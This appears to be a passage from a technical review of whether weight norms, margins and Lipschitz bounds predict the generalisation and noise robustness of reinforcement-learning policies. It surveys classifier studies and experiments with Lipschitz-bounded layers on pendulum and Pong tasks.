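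Flatness-seeking training does not always help. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to shop on a simulated website, then added random noise to its internal activations. The standard agent's success rate fell from 57.0% to 18.7%. The SAM agent did worse both with and without the noise, falling from 52.3% to 15.2%. The agent trained with the paper's own method, which adds less noise during training to the most sensitive parts of the network, did better, falling from 60.0% to 30.1%.

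Wang and colleagues also plotted how the success rate changed under combinations of two random disturbances, and the plot was flatter for their method than for standard training. The plots used the same type of disturbance as the noise test, so flatness and robustness were almost the same measurement, and the result is not independent evidence that one predicts the other. The disturbances affected the model's weights and activations, while its observations stayed correct.

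## Whether weight norms predict generalisation to new environments and data

Theorists were using norm products to bound the generalisation gap a decade before Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues computed them for policies under noise. Researchers have tested this older use far more thoroughly, mostly on image classifiers, and the product of spectral norms has predicted the gap poorly. In the largest study, networks with larger products usually had smaller gaps.

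### Norms in generalisation theory

Networks with large weights can fit their training data in more ways than networks with small weights can, and some of these fits depend on chance patterns in the data. Limiting the norms therefore limits how far test performance can fall below training performance. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) proved a bound on this gap using the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) used the product of the spectral norms, multiplied by a sum of norm ratios. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2018) reached a similar result with a PAC-Bayesian argument, based on how much random change to its weights a network can tolerate. In *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) compare the three bounds and improve the one from 2015.

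In the table, $m$ is the number of training examples, $B$ the maximum length of an input, $d$ the number of layers and $h$ the width. The ratio $r_j$ is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of $W_j$, divided by the spectral norm of $W_j$.

| Bound | Leading term | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius product, 2015 | $\frac{B}{\sqrt m}\,2^d\prod_j\lVert W_j\rVert_F$ | 4.1 |
| Spectral product with row lengths, 2017 | $\frac{B}{\sqrt m}\prod_j\lVert W_j\rVert_2\big(\sum_j r_j^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}$ | 1.3 |
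| Spectral product with width, 2018 | $\frac{B}{\sqrt m}\prod_j\lVert W_j\rVert_2\big(d^2h\sum_j\lVert W_j\rVert_F^2/\lVert W_j\rVert_2^2\big)^{1/2}$ | 1.3 |
| Improved Frobenius product, 2017 | $\frac{B}{\sqrt m}\,\sqrt d\prod_j\lVert W_j\rVert_F$ | 0.9 |

The example has three random 64 × 64 matrices at a common initial scale, inputs of length at most 1 and a million training examples. The values leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they allow only a rough comparison. Three of the four exceed 1, the highest possible error rate, so they are uninformative even with a million examples. With 200 examples, the smallest value rises from 0.9 to 63.

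For a ten-layer network, replacing $2^d$ with $\sqrt d$ reduces the factor from 1,024 to 3.2. But the product of the layers' norms usually grows with depth too. As Golowich and colleagues point out, it is at least $2^d$ if every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2 or more. They also prove that a bound for all networks within given norm limits must, in general, contain a product of norms. That result concerns the worst network within the limits, which training may never produce.

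For classifiers, the bounds also use the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a network scores the correct class 3 and the runner-up 1, the margin is 2. Dividing this by a norm product of 10 gives a normalised margin of 0.2. Doubling the output layer's weights doubles both the margin and the norm product, so the normalised margin stays at 0.2. This is reasonable because the network still chooses the same class.

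All these bounds assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution. A noisy observation comes from a different distribution, so the bounds do not cover it, even though they contain the same product of weight norms as the Lipschitz bound. If that product stays the same, using a hundred times as many training examples reduces the bound on the generalisation gap to a tenth but leaves the Lipschitz bound unchanged.

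For policies, the independent examples have to be whole environments, such as game levels, because each observation within a run depends on the policy's earlier actions. Song and colleagues start from a bound for this case. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $m$ training levels,

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\mathrm{Rad}_m+O\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}}\Big).$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathrm{Rad}_m$ measures how well the available policies can fit an arbitrary split of the levels, with high rewards on some and low rewards on the others. To calculate it, we give each level a random label of +1 or −1 and find the policy whose rewards best match the labels. The complexity is the average strength of this match over random labels, and it is close to zero if no policy's reward depends on the level. Bounding it with weight norms again requires a guaranteed limit on how much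 a change in the policy can change the reward, and Song and colleagues have no such guarantee for simulated robots.

### Irrelevant features that differ between levels

Song and colleagues built environments in which overfitting has a single known cause. The dynamics and rewards are the same in every level, and only the observation differs:

$$o=\begin{pmatrix}W_c\\ W_\theta\end{pmatrix}s .$$

All levels share the matrix $W_c$, while each level $\theta$ has its own random matrix $W_\theta$. Both matrices preserve all the information in the state $s$, so the policy can control the system on a training level with either block of features. On a new level, only the shared block is useful. The level-specific block is like the scoreboard in *Sonic*, which helped the policy on the training levels but misled it elsewhere.

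Their simplest task is linear-quadratic control. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, the cost is quadratic, and the policy is a matrix $K$ that maps observations to actions. By default, the observation has 100 shared features and 1,000 level-specific ones. The cost can be computed exactly from $K$, so they could train by exact gradient descent, without the random sampling of ordinary reinforcement learning. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific features.

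A one-step version of the task, which they solve exactly, shows how the norm relates to the gap. The state is a random vector of $n$ numbers, the policy acts once, and the cost is half the squared length of the state plus the action. The ideal policy cancels the state using only the shared features. Suppose instead that gradient descent starts from zero weights and trains on $m$ levels. It finds the solution with the smallest norm, which takes a fraction $m/(m+1)$ of its response from the shared features and the rest from level-specific ones. With $p$ level-specific features, its expected cost on new levels is

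$$\frac{n}{2(m+1)^2}\Big(1+\frac{nm}{p}\Big).$$

The values below are for $n=10$ and $p=1{,}000$. All three policies have zero cost on the training levels, so their cost on new levels equals the generalisation gap.

| Policy | Spectral norm of K | Expected cost on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm, 1 training level | 0.71 | 1.26 |
| Smallest norm, 10 training levels | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| Ideal | 1 | 0 |

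Policies with larger norms generalise better in this setting. Spreading the response over both blocks of features keeps the norm low, but the part of the response that relies on level-specific features fails on a new level.

Random initial weights have the opposite effect. Gradient descent changes $K$ only in the directions that the training observations span, and in the example each training level spans 10 of the 1,010 directions. Training leaves the initial weights in all other directions unchanged, and these weights act on the features of new levels. After training on one level, they add about 0.75 to the expected cost if their standard deviation is 0.1, and about 75 if it is 1. A policy that does nothing has a cost of 5. Larger initial weights raise both the norm and the generalisation gap, so comparing policies with different initial scales would favour the norm as a predictor.

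### Why extra layers moved the norms apart

In the full task, Song and colleagues split the policy into several matrices, $K=K_0K_1\cdots K_j$. They added 100 × 100 layers or widened the hidden layer of a two-layer policy. There are no activations between the layers, so the policy can still represent only linear functions. Both changes reduced the generalisation gap, as well as the spectral, Frobenius and nuclear norms of the end-to-end matrix $K$ (the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values).

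Song and colleagues attribute this to implicit regularisation, a tendency of gradient descent to find simpler solutions in larger networks. The starting weights may explain part of the effect of depth. Each layer started as an orthogonal matrix multiplied by 0.5, so every added layer halves the end-to-end norm before training begins. A smaller starting norm leaves less random weight in the directions that training never changes. The starting weights can't explain the benefit of width, because widening such a layer generally doesn't change the end-to-end scale.

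None of the tested measures based on the layers' own norms predicted how the generalisation gap changed with depth. The product of spectral norms already diverged from the gap at two layers. Multiplying it by the correction sums from the 2017 and 2018 bounds made it grow too fast, and the product of Frobenius norms also failed. When width varied, only the product of nuclear norms followed the gap. This is weak support for that measure, because it was the only one of several candidates to succeed and it did not work for depth.

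The end-to-end norm can fall while the product of the layers' norms rises, because one layer can shrink the directions that another stretches, as in the earlier rescaling example. The product reflects only the stretching.

Suppose a one-layer policy is the identity matrix, with a spectral norm of 1, and a two-layer policy consists of

$$K_0=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_0K_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

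Going from one layer to two halves the end-to-end norm, from 1 to 0.5, but quadruples the norm product, from 1 to 4.

The Frobenius product can rise even when no layer lengthens any vector. A 100 × 100 orthogonal matrix multiplied by 0.5 halves the length of every vector, yet its Frobenius norm is 5. At the start of training, each such layer halves the end-to-end norm and multiplies the Frobenius product by five. The correction sum in the 2018 bound has a similar problem, since each of these layers adds 100 to it.

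For a linear policy, multiplying the weight matrices and taking the norm of the result avoids the problem. A policy with nonlinear activations has no single end-to-end matrix. Its closest equivalent is the Jacobian, which varies with the observation, or a tighter estimate of the Lipschitz constant.

Song and colleagues also penalised the layers' norms during training, which reduced the gap. Penalising the first layer alone was especially effective, but they warn that this may be due to the construction. The first layer receives the level-specific features through separate weights, so a penalty can directly reduce the policy's use of them. In a real image, irrelevant pixels move around and share weights with relevant ones.

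### Game levels and memorisation

Outside the linear setting, Song and colleagues used PPO to train policies on standard control tasks with the same kind of observation, using 30 shared features, 100 level-specific features and ten training levels. Larger networks often generalised better, but the effect depended on the task and the activation function. Extra tanh layers helped on CartPole and extra width helped ReLU policies on Swimmer, but deep tanh networks could train poorly on HalfCheetah.

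They then compared three convolutional networks from earlier work on games: NatureCNN (about 600,000 parameters), IMPALA (about 622,000) and IMPALA-LARGE (about 823,000). In one test, the policy received only level-specific features, now as an image, so it could succeed only by memorising the levels. On a linear-quadratic task, NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorise two but not five, and IMPALA-LARGE could not memorise even two. The largest network memorised the least and generalised best, which is the opposite of what we would expect if more parameters meant more overfitting.

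CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels, was a more realistic test because the dynamics also change between levels. Larger fully connected networks again did better, but Song and colleagues trained them on an unlimited supply of levels, so the higher scores may reflect better learning rather than a smaller generalisation gap.

The raw norms of these policies kept rising after training had begun to plateau, with no matching change in performance. A softmax policy gains by giving more probability to actions it already prefers. If the scores of two actions are 2 and 0, the policy chooses the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. Doubling the scores raises this to 98% without changing which action it prefers, so training can keep increasing the weights.

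Normalised margins should remove this effect. Song and colleagues computed them from the states and actions in the policy's recent experience, using three different norm measures as the divisor. The distribution of margins settled during training, but the norm term grew so fast with network size that the average normalised margin was lower for larger networks. Lower margins are usually taken to predict worse generalisation, yet the larger networks generalised better. Margins also have a less direct meaning for policies than for classifiers. A small margin may separate two equally good actions, and a confident choice may be harmless or fatal depending on what happens next.

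In another experiment, the same researchers trained 16 large architectures, most of them designed for image recognition, on 100 CoinRun levels. All 16 reached training scores of 9 or 10, but their test scores ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. The researchers did not compare these scores with weight norms, although the experiment would have suited a broader test of norms.

### Linear regions change little during training

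A policy's weight norms can rise without the policy becoming more intricate. A ReLU policy divides its observation space into regions, one for each combination of active units, and within each region the action is a linear function of the observation. The number of regions a trajectory crosses is therefore another measure of complexity, one that does not depend on how steep the function is. For example, multiplying the output layer by ten makes every slope ten times steeper without moving any boundary between regions.

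In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Cohan, Kim and colleagues counted the linear regions of policies trained with PPO on four simulated locomotion tasks. They used 18 network shapes, with 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers, and five random seeds for each. They calculated density by dividing the number of region boundaries crossed by the trajectory's length and the number of units.

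The researchers expected the density of regions to rise sharply where the policy spends its time, since smaller regions allow finer control. Along trajectories recorded from the fully trained policy, the density rose by only about 50% over training. Along the trajectories the policy produced at each stage, it fell, because early trajectories were short and crossed many regions for their length. The final density was about the same along trajectories of random actions as along the policy's own, so training had not concentrated regions where they would be most useful. Deeper networks had moderately higher densities.

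Cohan and colleagues conclude that training mostly fine-tunes the function without making it much more complex. Together with the CoinRun result, this suggests that part of the growth in norms is growth in scale, although the tasks and networks were different. Cohan and colleagues did not measure weight norms, generalisation or robustness, so their study does not show whether region density would be a better predictor than norms. Training by imitation did not produce the general rise in density.

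### Thousands of image classifiers

The policy experiments compare few networks and change few settings. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers much more thoroughly. It used three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. This gave 2,187 convolutional networks in the main analysis, trained on the small colour images of CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second dataset of house numbers brought the total above 10,000 networks.

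They stopped training each network when its training loss reached a fixed value, rather than after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the difference in generalisation.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* computed Kendall's tau between each of more than 40 measures and the generalisation gap, both across all networks and within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting. It averaged the within-group values for each setting, then took the mean over the seven settings, $\Psi$. A measure that succeeds only because it reflects one influential setting scores lower on $\Psi$ than on overall tau. For example, a measure that captured depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have an overall tau of 0.362 but a $\Psi$ of only 0.11.

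| Measure | Overall tau | Ψ | Depth only | Learning rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral product | −0.559 | −0.482 | −0.909 | −0.722 |
| Frobenius product | −0.297 | 0.117 | −0.909 | 0.538 |
| Total parameter norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 | 0.174 |
| Path norm | 0.370 | 0.280 | 0.925 | 0.216 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.762 |

A tau of −0.559 means that in about 78% of pairs, the network with the larger spectral product had the smaller gap. The correlation was negative for all seven settings. The total parameter norm was barely better than chance, ordering 54% of pairs correctly, and the path norm ordered about 69% correctly. The best measure was a form of sharpness, based on how far the weights can move, relative to their size, before the training error rises. On the house numbers, the spectral product's tau was again −0.56, while tau rose to 0.37 for the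 parameter norm and 0.56 for the path norm.

The Frobenius product failed mainly because of depth. Deeper networks have more factors in the product, and in this collection they also generalised better. A variant that adjusts for depth scored the same on the other six settings, but its overall tau was 0.418 instead of −0.297. The failure on depth contradicts Song and colleagues, who describe the Frobenius product as effective for depth in supervised learning. When only the weight decay changed, the Frobenius product had a tau of 0.731, which is encouraging for studies of policies that all have the same shape.

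That explanation doesn't apply to the spectral product, which failed within every setting. For example, more dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, usually reduced the gap but was associated with larger norms. The spectral and Frobenius products followed similar patterns in the entropy study on the two chaotic systems, but their correlations had opposite signs among classifiers trained at different learning rates. A result for one norm in one setting therefore may not hold for others.

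Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to judging a measure by its average error. They argue that a theory claiming to explain generalisation should not fail completely under some ordinary change, even if it does well on average. If a measure predicts the effect of nine changes perfectly and always gets the tenth wrong, its average error is 10% but its worst-case error is 100%.

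They trained thousands of networks on the same two datasets, varying width, depth, learning rate and the amount of training data. They then checked whether each of 24 measures predicted which network had the larger generalisation gap, using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Every measure was wrong 100% of the time under some change to these settings, so none beat chance by worst-case error. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but none predicted the effects of width or depth well. Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed.

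A measure can fail this strict criterion and still be useful within a narrow range. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that theories need a limited scope. An engineer comparing policies of the same shape, trained on the same task, only needs a measure that works for those policies. But the engineer has to know in advance the range in which the measure works, and the policy studies have not established it.

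A norm can predict generalisation without causing it. For example, a linear classifier $w$ assigns a class according to the sign of $w^\top x$. The support vector machine finds the smallest $w$ that separates the classes by a fixed score margin, and its error has a bound that grows with $\lVert w\rVert$. Harder data require a larger $w$, so the norm contains information about the error. But multiplying $w$ by ten after training changes no predictions, so the error stays the same while the bound grows tenfold.

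The same applies to a game-playing policy that always takes the action with the highest score. But if a continuous controller outputs a motor torque, multiplying its output layer by ten multiplies every torque by ten, up to the motor's limits, so the scale of that layer affects its behaviour. Norms may therefore be more informative for continuous controllers than for classifiers, and their failures on image data do not show that they would also fail for controllers.

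### Small changes in training, large changes in norms

Recent work has strengthened the case against norms in classifiers. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call a measure fragile if minor changes in training alter it drastically while test error stays about the same. They focus on the path norm, which was the best norm in the table above and is unaffected by rescaling individual ReLU units.

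In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing, with training sets from 100 to 50,000 examples. With stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about $10^5$ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the Adam optimizer at the same learning rate, it fluctuated near $10^{-1}$. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error hardly differed between the three training methods.

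The norm also kept changing after the network had learned to classify every training example correctly. It slowly declined under stochastic gradient descent but rose about a hundredfold under Adam at the higher learning rate. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam keeps increasing the scale of the scores even when no training errors remain, much like the softmax effect in CoinRun.

They also prove a result for networks whose normalisation layers make the output independent of the scale of the weights. Any run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay has a matching run with an exponentially rising learning rate and a changing weight decay. The two runs compute the same function at every step, but the weights in the second can be larger by any chosen factor. A norm that depends on the scale of these weights can therefore take almost any value for the same classifier.

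Small control policies usually have no normalisation layers, so the proof does not apply to them. The optimizer results are more relevant, because learning rates and optimizers are among the first things people change when they train policies. The path norm varied by six orders of magnitude between equally good classifiers. If it varied as much between equally good policies, it would be useless for comparing them, but nobody has yet repeated the test on policies.

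Zhang and Louis accept the objection that a measure should respond to the optimizer, because different optimizers find different solutions, but they say it should change only when the predictions do. They recommend measuring the function itself. Their example estimates how likely random weights are to produce a function that fits the training data. It correctly ranked three image datasets by difficulty and followed the fall in error as data increased. But it does not depend on the trained weights, so two policies trained in the same environments with different entropy coefficients would get the same score, and an engineer could not use it to choose between them.

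### What a comparable study of policies would need

The policy experiments lack most of the controls used in the classifier studies. The entropy study varied only one setting, and Song and colleagues mainly varied the size and type of network. Neither paper reports a rank correlation between norms and outcomes.

A useful study could be much smaller than that of Jiang and colleagues. It could train a single network shape with three values each of learning rate, entropy coefficient and weight decay, and ten seeds per combination. That makes 270 policies, and small control networks train quickly. Keeping the shape fixed would remove the effect of depth that made the Frobenius product a poor predictor. Comparing policies that differ in only one setting would show whether a norm predicts generalisation only for some causes of variation.

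The stopping rule also needs to change. Policy studies usually train for a fixed number of interactions, as the entropy study and Cohan and colleagues did. Some policies then end up better trained than others, which may affect both their norms and their generalisation. Researchers could instead save each policy when it first reaches a set reward, much as Jiang and colleagues trained each network to a fixed training loss.

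Most of all, researchers should test the same policies on both new levels and noisy observations. The entropy study tested only robustness to noise, and Song and colleagues tested only generalisation to new levels, so the conflict between their results could come from differences in the property tested, the networks or the tasks. Measuring both properties for each policy might show that a norm predicts sensitivity to noise but not the generalisation gap, which the difference between the two kinds of bound would allow.

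## Experiments that limit a policy's Lipschitz bound

When researchers compare policies only after training, whatever changed the weights may also have changed the robustness. To test the cause more directly, they can set an upper bound $\gamma$ on the Lipschitz constant before training and build the network so that it can't exceed this bound. If policies with lower bounds then resist disturbances better, and nothing else varied, the bound caused the difference. It may have made the trained policy less sensitive or changed how the policy learned.

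### Four types of bounded layer

Barbara and colleagues compared four types of layer, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A network of such layers also has a constant of at most 1, and multiplying both its input and its output by $\sqrt\gamma$ raises the limit to $\gamma$. For each type, a formula converts unconstrained parameters into weights that keep the layer's constant at or below 1, so ordinary gradient methods can train the network.

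Spectral normalisation divides a matrix $V$ of free parameters by its spectral norm:

$$W=\frac{V}{\lVert V\rVert_2}.$$

Programs estimate the norm by multiplying a vector by $V$ and then by $V^\top$, which turns it towards the direction that $V$ stretches most. One round per training step is usually enough, because the weights change slowly.

Dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value preserves the ratios between its singular values, so if one is much larger than the rest, the rest become small. In the earlier rescaling example, the diagonal entries 10 and 0.1 become 1 and 0.01, and the second reading almost disappears. A random 64 × 64 matrix at a common initial scale has a largest singular value of about 2, but the root mean square of its singular values is 1. After normalisation, each such layer roughly halves a change in a random direction. Four layers reduce the change to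 about a sixteenth, and the activations shrink it further, while the Lipschitz bound stays at 1.

The almost-orthogonal (AOL) layer rescales each column of $V$ separately. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, give the formula as

$$W=VD,\qquad D_{ii}=\Big(\sum_j\big|V^\top V\big|_{ij}\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

The sum adds the absolute inner products of column $i$ with every column, including itself. If the columns are orthogonal, the sum is just the squared length of column $i$, so every column ends up with length 1. The matrix with 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal becomes the identity. Columns that are not orthogonal to the others end up shorter than 1, which keeps the spectral norm at or below 1. In practice, trained layers of this type tend to be nearly orthogonal.

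The Cayley layer is exactly orthogonal. From a free square matrix $P$ it computes

$$Z=P-P^\top,\qquad W=(I+Z)^{-1}(I-Z).$$

Since $Z^\top=-Z$, the factors cancel in $W^\top W$ and leave the identity. For example,

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{gives}\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which is a quarter turn. A square orthogonal layer keeps the full length of every change, but for the same reason it can't reduce the influence of an irrelevant reading.

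The Sandwich layer, which Wang and Manchester introduced, places the activation between two matrices and limits the whole combination instead of each matrix:

$$g(h)=\sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\sigma\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bh+b\big),\qquad AA^\top+BB^\top=I .$$

Here $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and a version of the Cayley formula produces $A$ and $B$. To see why the layer's constant is at most 1, let $\delta$ be a change in $h$, let $d$ and $e$ be the resulting changes in the activation's inputs and outputs, and write $y=B^\top\Psi e$. Because the activation's slope lies between 0 and 1, $e_i^2\le e_id_i$ for every unit. Therefore

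$$
\begin{aligned}
\lVert g(h+\delta)-g(h)\rVert_2^2&=2\lVert\Psi e\rVert_2^2-2\lVert y\rVert_2^2\\
&\le 2\sqrt2\,y^\top\delta-2\lVert y\rVert_2^2\\
&=\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2-\lVert\sqrt2\,y-\delta\rVert_2^2\;\le\;\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 .
\end{aligned}
$$

This argument does not limit the entries of $\Psi$. For example, a layer could have two ReLU units without biases, $A=B=I/\sqrt2$, and a $\Psi$ with 0.1 and 10 on its diagonal. The uneven scalings cancel, as in the earlier rescaling example, so the layer computes $\mathrm{relu}(h)$, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, even though its norm product is 100. With tanh units, $\Psi$ also changes the shape of the activation, so training can produce a wider range of functions.

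A network can therefore have a low Lipschitz constant and a high norm product, and this also happens in trained networks. Wang and Manchester fitted a Sandwich network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 to a square wave. The product of its spectral norms was about 65.9. A search found a slope of 99.9% of the bound in this network, compared with 77.2% for AOL layers and 74.1% for orthogonal ones. With a bound of 10, the figures were 94.0%, 47.9% and 64.5%, respectively. They also prove that Sandwich layers can represent every network that satisfies the LipSDP-Neuron condition for a given bound.

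Image-based policies need the convolutional version, which is less flexible. *LipKernel* (2024), a paper on an alternative design, reports that this version requires circular padding, which treats opposite edges of an image as neighbours, and that the original implementation accepts only image sizes that are powers of two.

### Swinging up a pendulum

The pendulum task is a demanding test for smooth policies, because the best policy switches sharply between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other. The reward at each step is

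$$r=-(\alpha^2+0.1\,\dot\alpha^2+0.001\,u^2),$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle from upright, $\dot\alpha$ the angular velocity and $u$ the torque.

Barbara and colleagues trained ten policies with Sandwich layers at each bound, using different random seeds. They also trained ten ordinary networks without a bound. The ordinary networks had four layers of 32 tanh units, and the Sandwich networks had four layers of 21, so the two types had a similar number of parameters. They tuned the training settings on the ordinary networks and used the same settings for the bounded ones, so the tuning did not favour the bounded policies.

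The policy with a Lipschitz bound of 4 had a final test reward of −157, compared with −153 for the ordinary network. It kept the pendulum upright with a delay of 0.1 seconds, and the pendulum only wobbled under adversarial observation errors of length up to 0.11. The ordinary policy failed both tests. With this bound, an error of length 0.11 can change the network's output by at most 0.44, while the torque has a range of 2, so the Lipschitz bound on the action is informative here, unlike for most trained policies.

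The adversarial test was also stronger than usual because the simulator was differentiable, so the attack could minimise the reward directly over windows of 50 samples instead of only maximising the change in action at each step. The results were averages over the ten policies and 1,024 random starting states.

Robustness to both disturbances improved steadily as the bound fell, until a bound of 3 impaired control. All the other policies reached about the same reward without disturbances, so differences in baseline performance can't explain the trend. The policies with a bound of 3 may not have been sensitive enough to correct the pendulum's motion, as in the earlier scalar example.

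### Four types of policy in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle and the first to 21 points wins. The score is the policy's points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. The policy receives greyscale images and chooses among a few paddle movements. Barbara and colleagues trained four policies with different seeds for each layer type and bound. They again used PPO and settings chosen for an ordinary convolutional network.

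They tested each policy with uniform random noise and with two adversarial attacks, one limiting the Euclidean length of the disturbance and the other limiting its largest entry. Both attacks used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the image to change the network's output more and brings the disturbance back within its limit after each step. The last three columns of the table give the smallest disturbance of each kind that made the average score negative. A dash means the policies already lost without any disturbance.

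| Layer type | Chosen bound | Empirical lower bound | Score without disturbance | Random noise | Attack, p = 2 | Attack, p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | – | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 60 | 24.7 | 1.21 | 15.0 | 9.80 | 0.21 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
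| AOL | 60 | 15.3 | 1.31 | 12.4 | 19.2 | 0.52 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Cayley | 60 | 34.8 | 20.6 | 20.9 | 67.4 | 0.98 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 | 2.01 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 12.4 | 20.2 | 30.8 | 99.2 | 1.53 |
| Sandwich | 60 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 58.1 | 0.94 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

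Lowering the Sandwich policies' Lipschitz bound from 100 to 10 made them more robust to all three disturbances. Their score without disturbance fell slightly, from 20.2 to 19.5, so better play can't explain the improvement. At a bound of 5, both the score and the robustness were a little lower, perhaps because those policies had not finished training.

Sensitivity predicted robustness less well when layer types were compared at a Lipschitz bound of 60. Policies with spectral normalisation and those with Sandwich layers were similarly sensitive, with empirical lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant of 24.7 and 28.0. But the spectrally normalised policies lost to a Euclidean attack of size 9.8, while the Sandwich policies withstood attacks up to 58.1. The ordinary network's lower bound was 738, about thirty times that of the spectrally normalised policies, yet it withstood attacks up to 19.5,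 about twice the size that defeated them.

Much of this discrepancy comes from how the test defines losing. The normalised policy scored only 1.21 without disturbance, so an attack had to lower its score by little more than a point to beat it. An attack had to take over 20 points from the Sandwich policy to do the same. The size of the smallest winning attack therefore depends on both skill and robustness. A fairer test would compare policies that score the same without disturbance, or report the whole curve of points lost against attack size.

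In the table, the ordinary network and the Sandwich policy with a bound of 100 scored almost the same without disturbance, 20.1 and 20.2. The empirical lower bound on the Sandwich policy's Lipschitz constant was 17 times smaller, yet the policy withstood a Euclidean attack only 2.2 times larger and random noise only 7% stronger. Some of the 17-fold difference may come from the scale of the action scores, which affects the Lipschitz constant but not which action has the highest score.

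The Cayley and Sandwich policies with a Lipschitz bound of 60 both scored 20.6. The Cayley policies had a higher empirical lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, yet they withstood slightly larger attacks of both kinds. They tolerated less random noise. With only four seeds, these small differences may be due to chance. In Pong, large reductions in sensitivity improved robustness, but small differences in sensitivity did not reliably predict it.

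The norm product tracked robustness even less well. With the Lipschitz bound set to 60, the policies with spectral normalisation, AOL and Cayley layers had nearly the same norm product, but the Euclidean attacks that beat them had sizes of 9.8, 19.2 and 67.4 respectively.

### Why did spectral normalisation fail?

Neither spectral normalisation nor AOL ever produced a winning policy with a bound of 20 or less. Smoothness alone can't explain these failures, although Barbara and colleagues suggest that the layers restrict the network to very smooth functions, none of which plays well. The Sandwich policies with a bound of 5 scored 17.5, and their Lipschitz constants can't have exceeded 5. The policies with spectral normalisation and a bound of 20 had an average constant of at least 6.05 and scored −18.7. Smoother policies than the ones that failed can therefore play Pong well, and the normalised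 layers either can't represent those policies or make them hard to find.

Limiting a policy's Lipschitz constant changes how fast it learns as well as the final function. Cayley and Sandwich policies learned to win faster as the bound rose, while policies with spectral normalisation or AOL trained very slowly even at high bounds.

Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate these effects in value networks. A value network estimates the future reward of each action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They normalised only the layer before the output and tested the agents on 54 Atari games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human performance, the median score of a standard agent rose from 119 to 178. The median of a stronger agent, C51, rose from 182 to 248. Rainbow, which combines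 C51 with several other improvements to the learning algorithm, scored 227.

The better agents were not generally smoother. Gogianu and colleagues trained 2,400 agents on simplified versions of the games, varying the network size and which layers were normalised, and recorded the steepest slope they found in each network over 100,000 steps of play. Smoothness was strongly related to performance in *Space Invaders* but not at all in *Breakout*. Normalising some layers often improved the score while making the whole network less smooth than the baseline. This is possible because the remaining layers can grow to compensate.

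They then reproduced the benefit without limiting the network's function. Let $\rho$ be the product of the spectral norms of the chosen layers. Instead of normalising these layers, they divided the gradients by $\rho$ before passing them to the Adam optimizer. Adam divides a running average of the gradient, $v$, by the square root of a running average of its square, $s$, plus a small constant $\epsilon$. If $\rho$ changes slowly, the size of a step is proportional to

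$$\frac{v/\rho}{\sqrt{s}/\rho+\epsilon}=\frac{v}{\sqrt{s}+\rho\,\epsilon}.$$

With $v$, $\sqrt s$ and $\epsilon$ all equal to 0.001, the ratio is 0.5 for $\rho=1$ and 0.1 for $\rho=9$, so the steps become smaller as the weights grow. This adjustment alone recovered most of the gain from spectral normalisation, so Gogianu and colleagues conclude that the gain came mainly from better optimisation. A later thesis, *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023), makes the more cautious claim that the effect is not solely due to smoothness.

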